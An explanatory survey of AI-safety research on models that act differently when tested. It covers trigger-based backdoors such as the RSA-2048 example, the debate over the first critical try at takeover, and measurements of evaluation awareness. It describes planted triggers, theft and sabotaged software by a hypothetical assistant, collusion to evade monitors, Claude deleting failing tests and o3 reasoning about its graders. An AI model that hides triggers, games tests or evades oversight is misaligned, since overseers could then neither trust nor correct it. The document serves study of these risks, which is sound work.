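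One reply to the theorem, as to the "saferous" argument, is that a bias toward simple rules will exclude models that switch behavior in this way. Santos-Grueiro argues that the experiment undermines this reply, since ordinary fine-tuning produced the switch with little data. But the examples explicitly called for the switch, so even a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits would have learned it. The experiment shows that developers can easily put such a switch in a language model. None of the three preprints tests whether a model would develop one from examples of consistently good behavior.

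### How much a recognizable test can mislead

A model can behave differently in tests only if something it observes differs between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, turns this into a bound. Let R be the setting, either testing or real use, with equal probability. Let Z be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. It is zero if Z reveals nothing and about 0.69 if Z settles the question. If B is the largest possible loss, the average losses in testing and in use differ by at most

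B√(2 I(Z; R)).

A model's actions cannot contain more information than its observations do about whether it is in testing or real use. If its actions contain very little of this information, the model must act in nearly the same way in both settings.

If the only difference between tests and real use is a cue that identifies the setting correctly 51% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.0002, and the average losses can differ by at most 2% of B. If the model can always tell which setting it is in, the formula gives a limit of 1.18B, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed B. Weak cues also add up over a long task. If each of 10,000 emails contains an independent hint that is right 51% of the time, a model that goes with the majority of the hints will identify the setting correctly about 98% of the time.

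This gives developers a reason to make tests resemble real use. As in a similar finding by Ben-David and colleagues, test results are less informative when a classifier can easily tell test cases from real ones. The bound counts every difference, including incidental ones. A Portuguese invoice distinguishes real use from testing as well as an explicit announcement does, even if the model has no concept of being tested. Researchers have to measure how well current models recognize tests.

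The proof applies the same loss function in testing and in real use, so it assumes that an action counts as equally harmful in both. Suppose the assistant cannot tell the two settings apart and sends $10,000 to a fraudster in each, but the test account contains pretend money and the graders count only real losses. Its measured loss is then zero in the test and $10,000 in use. The bound holds only if graders score each test action as if it were real.

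Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove the information from inside the model. The method trains a small classifier to detect the setting from the model's last layer, while training the model to make the classifier fail. Santos-Grueiro tested it on planted misbehavior, using simple cues to represent testing and use. In one case, models wrote code that deleted a database table whenever the prompt gave the year as 2026. This behavior disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B at moderate training pressure but came back at higher pressure, and it persisted in Qwen2.5-7B at every pressure tried.

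In another case, a model agreed that the Earth is flat if the user's profile included "Flat Earther". For Qwen, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance about halfway through the range of pressures, but the model still used the cue, and kept agreeing, until the pressure was near its maximum.

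## Triggers that cannot be forged during training: the RSA-2048 example

Testers in Srivastava's models miss the trigger because they lack information, such as where to look or how to compute a certain function. Christiano devised an example in which testers know everything about a model and still cannot produce the input that makes it fail. The example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published.

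### Easy to check, hard to find

RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long, comes from a factoring contest that the cryptography firm RSA Laboratories ran from 1991 to 2007. The firm offered up to $200,000 for the factors of the largest numbers and withdrew the unclaimed prizes when the contest ended.

It is easy to check that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but harder to find 83 and 97 starting from 8,051. The difference in difficulty grows quickly as the numbers get longer. A laptop can multiply two 309-digit numbers in far less than a second. The largest number from the contest to be factored so far is RSA-896, which has 270 digits and was factored in September 2026. By the usual formula for the running time of the best known method on ordinary computers, factoring RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much computation. Mathematicians have not proved that factoring must be this hard, but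 they have searched for decades without finding a fast method for ordinary computers.

Suppose the office assistant handles every invoice honestly unless its input contains two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. If the input does, the assistant sends the company's money to an outside account. Testers with the assistant's complete design can read this rule, but they can't write an email that triggers it without factoring RSA-2048. Neither can a second AI system that searches for failing inputs. The design doesn't contain the factors, because the assistant only has to multiply the numbers it receives and check the product.

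Unlike Srivastava's cryptographic trigger, the RSA-2048 trigger relies on a function testers can compute, multiplication. They still cannot feasibly produce the trigger, because however many pairs of primes they multiply, each product will almost certainly be a number other than RSA-2048.

Christiano himself called the example silly. Developers who could read the rule that clearly would discard the model or block any email containing the factors. The example is a problem for methods that need an actual failing input, such as training the model on its own failures, because understanding a model perfectly does not always let developers produce such an input.

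The trigger also has to appear in real use eventually, or it would be harmless. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, the interviewer asks why any user would send a model these factors. Hubinger calls this a toy example that people probably wouldn't find in practice, but answers that rare opportunities might be enough for a deceptive model, as long as it isn't caught during training. He adds that a model with internet access can search for news that someone has factored the number, without waiting for a user to send the factors.

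### Conditions that are easier to check than to satisfy

Hubinger's 2019 analysis extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A deceptive model can behave well until its input meets such a condition, and testers will struggle to write an input that meets it.

One of his examples is a model that misbehaves only if the year is 2030. Testers can type "2030" into a prompt, but a capable model could check whether the prices, news and software versions in its input fit together, and testers in 2026 cannot know what will have happened by 2030.

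Other conditions might have no solution. Hubinger suggests a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed, but nobody knows whether such a proof exists. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, since mathematicians can show that a number is not prime without finding what divides it. An intermediate case is a text for which SHA-512, a standard function that turns any text into 512 random-looking bits, produces 512 zeros. Cryptographers strongly expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it.

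The difference matters if developers want to penalize a model for what it would do under a condition they cannot create. If they must first show that the condition can occur, a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis escapes the penalty. If they don't have to show this, they may penalize a safe model for behavior in an impossible situation. Developers who use Christiano's pseudo-inputs, which describe an input without producing it, face this choice.

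### What cryptographers have proved

Cryptographers have studied triggers similar to Christiano's that someone plants on purpose, which they call backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model that passes the bank's tests but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it.

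The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, forging a signature is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid ones. The dishonest company adds a small signature checker to the loan model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker approves the loan. Otherwise, the original model decides.

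This works for any model if one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Under this assumption, no efficient search without the key can find even one application on which the original and altered models disagree. As in the RSA-2048 example, this holds even if the searcher has a complete description of the altered model. The main difference is that here someone holds a key and can set off the trigger at will.

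The bank might try to remove the backdoor with extra training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in a network according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network with enough redundancy that changing a single weight has no effect, so gradient descent leaves the network exactly as it was. But a bank that noticed its training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

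An inspector who reads the network could also notice the signature checker, which the first construction does not hide. A second construction hides the tampering, but only in a simple kind of network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can tell the resulting network from one trained honestly, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard.

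The company triggers the hidden version by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who compares one altered application with the original learns the key. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could both resist copying and escape inspection in a network produced by a natural training method. They also describe their second construction as a proof of concept, because developers normally go on to train the random layers as well.

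### Could ordinary training produce such a trigger?

Both constructions require a saboteur, but Christiano is concerned about a model that develops this behavior through ordinary training. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how far the comparison holds by treating the training process as the attacker. No defense works against an attacker without limits, and any particular limit placed on the attacker may be unrealistic.

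ARC distinguishes inspecting a model in advance from checking each input as it arrives. Checking inputs is often easier, and in the RSA-2048 example it doesn't require factoring anything, because an email with the factors that reaches the assistant also reaches any system monitoring the assistant.

To study this kind of monitoring, ARC's researchers set up a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an original model and then receives a random trigger. The attacker builds a second model that behaves differently on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender is given either the original model with a random input or the second model with the trigger, and has to tell which of the two cases it is.

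A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a rule of the relevant kind. For neural networks, d is roughly the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, and flags the current input if their majority vote differs from the suspect model's answer. New models trained on the office assistant's answers to ordinary invoices would never learn its rule about RSA-2048, so they would handle the email containing the factors normally. Their vote would then differ from the assistant's answer, which would expose the assistant.

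ARC doubts that this method would work well against deceptive alignment. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning rather than on chance, so training new models could produce the same deception.

If the defender has only a realistic amount of computing power, the attacker can win under certain cryptographic assumptions. One is that a program called an obfuscator can scramble programs so thoroughly that two that do the same thing become impossible to tell apart. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but it takes a looser form of the problem seriously because people already find trained networks very hard to read. Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process. ARC compares this advantage to having the attacker's secret key, which would make the altered model easy to recognize.

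Triggers that a model learns from labeled examples are less worrying. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a training procedure that installs a hidden condition this way is also a method for learning the condition. A defender with access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and recover the condition. It also follows that no efficient training procedure of this kind can install a condition that no efficient method can learn.

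Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success at installing the trigger and the defender's success at recovering it rose together. When the secret made the condition as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

Kaneko notes that recovering a condition is different from producing an input that meets it. With RSA-2048, recovering the condition is trivial, but producing such an input is infeasible. The defender also needs labeled examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get.

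The result does point to a weakness in Christiano's example. Nobody can show a model the factors of RSA-2048 during training, so it cannot learn to react to them from labeled examples. The model would have to think of the condition on its own while working out how to recognize real use. That requires a capable model with a reason to deceive, which is a much stronger assumption than that a model picked up a bad habit from its data.

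Such a model might also leave evidence. In 2018 Christiano argued that a malign failure has to draw on abilities that the model uses in training, because training made those abilities intelligent. An assistant that waits for the factors must somehow check every email for them, including those in training, and an inspector could look for this check.

One suggestion is to edit the model's internals so that "misbehave if the factors appear" becomes "misbehave", then test whether the model misbehaves. This might wrongly flag a safe model that can predict how a hostile opponent would act, since a small edit could turn the prediction into behavior. It could also miss a dangerous model whose internal check for the factors is so scrambled that no small edit triggers the misbehavior.

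### How soon someone could factor RSA-2048

The factors of RSA-2048 remain unpublished as of October 2026. A quantum computer is the most likely way to find them, since Peter Shor showed in 1994 that one could factor large numbers efficiently. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which states and checks the mathematics in a formal proof language, draws on an estimate that the factoring would take about 6,190 logical qubits and 2.7 billion basic logic operations. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory that engineers build from many unreliable physical qubits.

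Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) that a quantum computer with fewer than a million physical qubits could factor such a number in under a week. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduces this to 139,000 qubits for a one-week run, or fewer than 100,000 for a run of about a month. The reduction comes from more efficient error correction, which requires hardware that is harder to build. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), each qubit would need links to ten others in a layout that does not fit on a flat surface. Researchers have also not yet simulated the error-correcting codes extensively or found efficient ways to decode them.

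Another approach spreads the work over several smaller machines. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, simulated a design with half a million qubits in linked modules. With fast enough links, it would take 16% longer than a single large machine. Like the earlier estimates, this one is for a machine that nobody has built.

Once someone publishes the factors, developers can put them in the training data and test the model on them. If the model's mistakes are low-stakes, this may be good enough. But a deployed assistant with internet access might find the factors and do something irreversible before its developers retrain it.

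Quantum computers would not rule out triggers of this kind either. The trigger could instead be the solution to a different problem, such as one of the lattice problems that cryptographers use to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

### Ordinary events, and plans that nobody can simulate

A researcher who posts as leogao accepts that the RSA-2048 example is contrived, but argues that ordinary future events can also serve as triggers. Many will be impossible for developers to predict or simulate, and a model could infer from any of them that it is no longer in training. When developers penalize the deception they find, the model may learn to deceive only in situations they did not cover. He considers RSA-2048 the clearest case of this wider problem and expects that a solution to it would mostly work for other cases.

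This argument works only if training favors deception, and leogao gives two ways that could happen. A deceptive model might steer its own training to preserve its goals. Or goals that lead to deception might be easier to learn than the intended ones, particularly if human values are complicated. He thinks both have a good chance of being true, but many researchers would dispute that.

Ordinary events are also weaker triggers than the factors of RSA-2048 because they are easier to fake. Anyone can expose a false factorization by multiplying the numbers, but a made-up news story can be convincing. Testers could invent next year's election result and see whether the assistant starts to misbehave. A cautious model might wait for hundreds of consistent details before misbehaving, but it would risk missing a real opportunity.

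Some everyday inputs do come with a check that testers cannot fake. If the company's bank digitally signs its messages, the assistant can verify the signatures, and testers cannot sign new messages in the bank's name. But they could replay old messages or ask the bank for help, which is much easier than factoring RSA-2048.

leogao's second worry remains even if developers keep checking the model after release. Suppose they simulate the consequences of each proposed action before allowing it. If the assistant tries to steal as soon as it sees the factors, the simulation can include the factors too, and it will reveal the theft. The harder case is an action that the assistant proposes earlier. For instance, it might offer to write new payment software that empties the company's account if the factors ever arrive. In a simulation without the factors, the software pays every bill correctly.

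A simulation is smaller than the world, so it will leave things out. For example, it cannot include the much faster computers of the future, because today's computers cannot simulate them. A model could therefore propose plans whose harm depends on something the simulation lacks. This can happen even on familiar tasks, because judging an action by its results requires knowing those results.

One response is to reject every plan that might remove the developers' safeguards in a way they do not understand, but leogao considers recognizing such plans an open problem. Another is to find a reliable way to get a model to report what it knows, a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Developers could then ask the assistant whether it expects the new software to disable their controls. However, an honest answer would reveal only what the assistant expects, and the software might disable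 the controls in a way the assistant did not foresee.

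## Real opportunities to seize control

A real opportunity to seize control is missing from training because offering one as a test would be too dangerous, whereas the factors of RSA-2048 are missing because nobody can compute them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since at least 2022 that the lack of a safe test makes aligning highly capable AI much harder than most engineering. Most of his critics in the field accept that nobody can safely run this test, but they disagree with him about how much developers can learn from the tests they can run.

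### The argument step by step

An AI system has a decisive strategic advantage if it could disempower humanity by trying to. Several systems can also have one together. The argument goes like this:

1. If AI development continues, one or more AI systems will eventually have a real opportunity to seize control.
2. Developers cannot safely test what a system does with a real opportunity, because they may not get a second attempt if the system takes it.
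3. They can safely stage an opportunity, but it differs from a real one because a system that takes it gains no actual control.
4. A trustworthy system turns down the staged opportunity. A system that is waiting for a real one also turns it down, if it suspects that this one is fake.
5. Good behavior in staged cases therefore fits both kinds of system.
6. So when a real opportunity comes, safety depends on good behavior carrying over from the staged cases, and nobody can check beforehand that it will.

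The company could give its office assistant a pretend bank account and leave it unsupervised for a week. An honest assistant would leave the money alone, but so would a dishonest one that noticed the bank's exchange rates never changed and realized the account was fake.

How much the developers learn from such a test depends on how often a dishonest assistant would steal in a staged case. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the assistant is waiting to steal, and that a waiting assistant would steal in 30% of staged cases. If the cases are independent, ten tests without a theft reduce their estimate from 20% to about 0.7%. If a waiting assistant recognizes every staged case, their estimate should stay at 20% however many tests they run. The cases are also probably not independent, since an assistant that sees through one fake account will probably see through the next.

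The conclusion is only that developers can't check the decisive case in advance. To predict disaster from this, Yudkowsky needs further reasons to think that good behavior won't carry over to that case.

### Ten dollars and a billion

Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022. Its third point was that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where a misaligned system would kill everyone. He accepted that researchers could gather many kinds of information before then, but elsewhere in the list he was very pessimistic about how useful it would be.

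He returned to the subject in 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). In his simplest comparison, someone who reliably pays back ten dollars may still run off with a billion without having changed at all, because they can work out when stealing is worth it.

He also imagines philosophers in a Greek city-state who want to choose a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows that they are watching and that adults can punish him. By the time he rules the city, nobody can punish him, and he has an adult's mind. Developers who test an early AI system face both problems, because a later system will have better opportunities to seize control and will think differently.

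Most of the essay's other examples come from engineering and war. One is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. A plan to retrain an AI system whenever it goes wrong has a similar weakness, because some failures could prevent the retraining.

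NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidizer vapor leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced a leak that long in zero gravity.

Yudkowsky concludes that mathematical guarantees are useless once the training and deployment distributions differ. This is slightly too strong, since the bound by Ben-David and colleagues allows for such a shift. But developers can't calculate that bound for a situation they can't sample.

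These examples show that first attempts can fail despite expert care, but they don't show how often. Carlsmith points to the moon landing as a complex project that worked the first time it had to. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that Germany had only one try at invading France in 1940 and succeeded.

Cubesats, small satellites that universities often build from standard parts, show roughly how often beginners fail. According to a former aerospace engineer in the discussion below *Irretrievability*, about half of those launched through 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer thinks this was mostly because companies launched many copies of one design and universities bought parts that had already flown. AI developers also reuse methods that worked before, but they have never used them on a system that could take over.

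### One system or many

Yudkowsky's phrase doesn't specify what makes a try critical. In 2024, Carlsmith pointed out that sipping from a new bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, because someone who wrongly assumes it isn't poisoned won't get to learn from the mistake. This is no reason to worry, since the water is almost certainly safe. Extinction from any cause would likewise leave no one to learn from the failure. Being unable to learn from a failure is alarming only if the failure is also reasonably likely and people can't learn enough from safer cases.

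Carlsmith focused on the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on people are relying on the systems' choices rather than on limits to what the systems can do. He distinguished four types of advantage.

An AI agent with a unilateral advantage could take over without help from any other. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any one system. This would be difficult if one system could improve or copy itself very quickly.

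A group of AI agents has a coordination advantage when its members are able to work together and could take over by doing so. This advantage is harder to prevent, because the obvious defense against a superhuman AI hacker is another superhuman AI guarding the network. If people rely on enough such guards, the guards and the systems they watch may be able to take over together. Developers could deny them private communication channels, but Carlsmith doubts that this would work for very capable agents whose interactions people do not understand.

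AI agents can also disempower people without any agreement among themselves, so cutting off communication between them does not prevent it. Carlsmith uses the term "short-term correlation advantage" for cases where people would be disempowered if enough AIs sought power separately within a short period. A war might give many systems the same opportunity at once, or one system's attempt might prompt others to join in.

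With a long-term correlation advantage, separate grabs for power would add up to a takeover even if they were spread over a long period. People have a better chance of preventing this kind of takeover, because if one system escapes its developers' control six months before another, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second escapes.

These distinctions add to the situations that training examples lack. Developers who test the office assistant by itself learn little about what it would do if thousands of other systems had already started to seize power.

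### What has to carry over

Carlsmith breaks the required generalization into four tasks in his 2025 essay on safe motivations. Developers must get a system to follow instructions on inputs that are safe to test. They must make sure it isn't faking this obedience, which would spoil their evidence about everything else. The system then has to keep following instructions on inputs that give it a real opportunity to take control. Finally, the instructions themselves must rule out taking control. He expects this last task to be comparatively easy, because almost any reasonable instructions forbid sabotage and escape.

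A system that never faked its behavior in testing can still change when it has a real opportunity to seize control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an example in the discussion below *Irretrievability*. A system might sincerely follow its instructions throughout testing and then take charge of a research program, with a huge number of copies of itself debating strategy and philosophy. The copies would come across ideas and arguments that no test contained, and some of these might change their goals. The argument from staged opportunities therefore applies to some honest systems as well as deceptive ones.

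Carlsmith hopes developers can study similar changes on safe inputs, as long as the system is not trying to hide the results. For instance, they could give copies of the assistant a month of unsupervised debate in a closed environment and see whether their behavior changes. He notes that developers can run far more controlled experiments on an AI system than psychologists can on people. They can test the system on a huge variety of safe inputs, isolate whatever causes a bad response, and repeat the process after each change in training.

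This plan could fail if developers can't judge whether an answer is good, because they may then reward lies by mistake and teach the system bad motives. Carlsmith adds that a system that sometimes lies or cheats won't necessarily try to take over at the first opportunity.

He also expects more than one leap from safe to dangerous inputs, because later systems will have opportunities that earlier ones did not. Success on the first leap is some evidence that the method works, and developers can use the system they have made safe to help with the next.

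### What smaller failures can teach

Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and he says Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims.

One of his reasons is that developers keep training AI systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so no method has to keep working through a single drastic jump. He also doubts that systems could hide their abilities for long, because training favors those that do impressive things. And he thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If deceptive alignment turns out to be a real problem, he sees a more than 50% chance that researchers can study it in the laboratory.

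Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, wrote a similar list of objections in 2022. He suggested that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. If an assistant moved money and left the transfer in its own log, for example, developers could study the incident. Restating his view below Yudkowsky's essay in 2026, he wrote that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can reduce it substantially by preparing with weaker systems. They can do alignment research on these systems, use them as researchers and strengthen the world's defenses. How much this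 helps depends partly on how much time they have and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, criticizes the form of the argument. He points out that people often need a machine to work in conditions where they haven't tested it, and it often does. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agrees that it would be foolish to trust AI systems with power just because they behaved well without it, but he thinks the danger comes mainly from systems that are already working against their developers.

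Shlegeris therefore separates the capability level at which AI systems start plotting to take over from the level at which they could succeed. If they start plotting long before they could succeed, researchers can test remedies on systems that are too weak to take over. If they start long after, there will be a period when very capable systems are not plotting and can help with the research. Developers get neither benefit if the two levels are close together, but he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

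Kokotajlo points out a drawback of the early-plotting case. The further apart the two levels are, the less the systems researchers test their remedies on resemble the ones that could take over.

Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt describes another difficulty. Suppose systems above some level of capability can reliably hide their plotting, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers can then study plotting only in systems too weak to hide it reliably, but their remedies have to work in systems capable of takeover. In systems just below the first level, even a promising result is ambiguous. If researchers catch fewer of them plotting after a new kind of training, the training may have stopped the plotting or only taught the systems to conceal it. Greenblatt still thinks researchers can probably study the problem in advance, though they could easily do it badly.

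In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, Greenblatt argues that the dispute is over how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Both sides agree that some of it will, and he thinks nothing in Yudkowsky's essay shows how much.

### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky thinks the question is whether researchers will learn enough beforehand, and he says critics misread him as claiming they can't learn anything. France learned a great deal from the First World War. It built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that he thinks would easily have held in that war, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans got through too quickly for that, and France fell before it could use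 what it had learned.

He does not think gradual progress solves the problem either. In an exchange with Shlegeris, he compared AI systems to dragons growing up in a city. However slowly the dragons grow, and however many owners they have, they will one day be strong enough to burn the city down, and their owners will have experience only with dragons that were too weak to do so.

Yudkowsky also illustrated his pessimism with rough numbers. In his example, two dozen things change when AI systems become able to take over. Researchers notice early signs of twelve of them, and they foresee another six and create them in the laboratory. They don't anticipate the other six. If two-thirds of their safety measures still work after those six surprises and one-third fail, he expects everyone to die.

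This follows only if every measure has to work. If three safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of surviving, and their failures are independent, all three survive in about 30% of cases, but at least one survives in about 96%. The 96% figure is the relevant one if the safeguards are monitors and any one of them can get the system shut down in time. But the failures may well not be independent. Engineers of life-critical software found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and a system trying to evade its monitors would look for weaknesses they share.

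Yudkowsky is also skeptical of plans in which several superintelligent systems keep each other in check. He expects the systems to make a deal with each other that leaves humans out. He adds that humans would get only one attempt at even a good plan of this kind.

The two men also disagreed about what to conclude from current models. Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting software tests it couldn't pass instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had halted AI development to solve this first. Shlegeris replied that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted such cheating years earlier. He also believed that better techniques had made it less common even as models became more capable, citing Anthropic's own measurements. Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter what researchers could have discovered in time, because missing one crucial fact is enough to be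 fatal.

If Shlegeris is right about the trend, it is evidence that developers can reduce failures they can see, but much weaker evidence that they can reduce failures a system hides until it can seize control.

### Which premises are in dispute

Few participants dispute that it would be reckless to test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to seize control, but more disagree about how closely developers can imitate one. One proposal is to raise AI systems inside a simulated world without their knowing it is simulated, so that developers can safely let them attempt a takeover. These systems could not be trained on ordinary internet text, because it is full of references to computers. The proposal's main proponent would transfer only the design to the real world, not the trained system. Critics reply that developers would still have to implement the design correctly the first time.

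If a system trained in the usual way is waiting for a real opportunity to seize control, whether it would turn down a staged one depends partly on its ability to tell the two apart. Researchers can measure that ability in current models.

AI systems will not necessarily get a real opportunity to seize control. People could stop short of building systems capable enough to do it, or keep power so widely distributed that no group of systems can seize it. Carlsmith considers it realistic to deny a single system this opportunity, but much harder to deny it to AI systems collectively.

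Some researchers at AI companies doubt that there will be a single decisive moment. They expect companies to give models longer tasks and more independence each year, so that any tendency to work against people shows up in increasingly large failures long before it could be fatal. A system might even attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of success, for instance because it expects a more capable successor to replace it, and people would then have a warning.

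The warnings may not be enough. A company under commercial pressure might make each failure rarer without removing its cause, leaving problems that are harder to detect. Developers who improve their monitoring after each failure still can't test it on a system with a real opportunity to seize control until such a system exists.

Kokotajlo expects several decisive moments, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next. He guesses that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through a single first critical try if they were no more overoptimistic than people usually are about their own projects. With two independent tries at those odds, they would have about a 56% chance of failing at least once. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing each other, but much of that risk comes from haste, secrecy and poor understanding of how AI works,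 rather than from the impossibility of testing AI systems with a real opportunity to seize control.

He treats "first" and "critical" as matters of degree that developers can influence. A try is less of a first if developers have already tested the system in realistic, very similar situations, provided the system did not recognize them as tests. Monitoring, backup safeguards and paying AI systems for their cooperation make a try less critical, because people would be more likely to survive a failure.

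## Whether models can tell a test from a real situation

A staged opportunity reveals little about a model that can tell it is staged. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. They can measure it by asking the model whether a situation is a test, or by looking for signs of suspicion in its written reasoning or internal computation.

### Asking models directly

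Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools.

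*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and found two flaws in the earlier design. Needham and colleagues chose their questions by how well they worked on GPT-4.1, but a fixed set of questions can understate another model's score by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model had produced the real-use transcripts, because every judge found Claude's more natural than other models'. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each of 12 models and tested the models on 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family.

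Some of the questions don't mention testing. One is whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. The office assistant could use the same clue, since overpaying a supplier that doesn't exist harms nobody.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models notice tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one without being asked. But this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

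A model can also score well at telling tests from real situations even if it tends to suspect that everything is a test. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), two judge models rated transcripts from 0 (real) to 1 (test). Tests averaged 0.966, and real use averaged 0.807. A cutoff of 0.95 sorted at least 90% of each group correctly, but the ratings taken at face value would class a typical real conversation as a probable test.

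In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found far fewer false alarms when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. The model labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

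Developers can remove such clues. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real coding sessions from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and had models do the same tasks in a simulated environment. When shown a real session and a simulated one side by side, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best got 62% right.

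The models were better at telling a test from a real situation when the simulated task included an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because developers probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work, which makes the task itself suspicious. Even if the office assistant's pretend bank were flawless, a week of unsupervised access to all the company's money would still look like a test. They add that a real task of this kind would look just as suspicious. If models treat both as tests, their behavior in the test is still a fair guide to their behavior in the real task.

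### When models raise the suspicion themselves

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, published *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* in September 2025. They studied an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only to improve its capabilities. Over that run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

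Two of the researchers followed this up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026). They report that the model never voiced this suspicion in tests of its capabilities, so it had not simply started voicing it everywhere. A broader habit, which they call metagaming, increased in both kinds of test. A model metagames when it reasons about graders, rewards or monitors that the task doesn't mention. This can help it score well on many tasks, which may be why training encouraged it.

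It was often hard to tell what the model believed from its reasoning, which used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. A model could also recognize an alignment test but misjudge which behavior the test rewarded.

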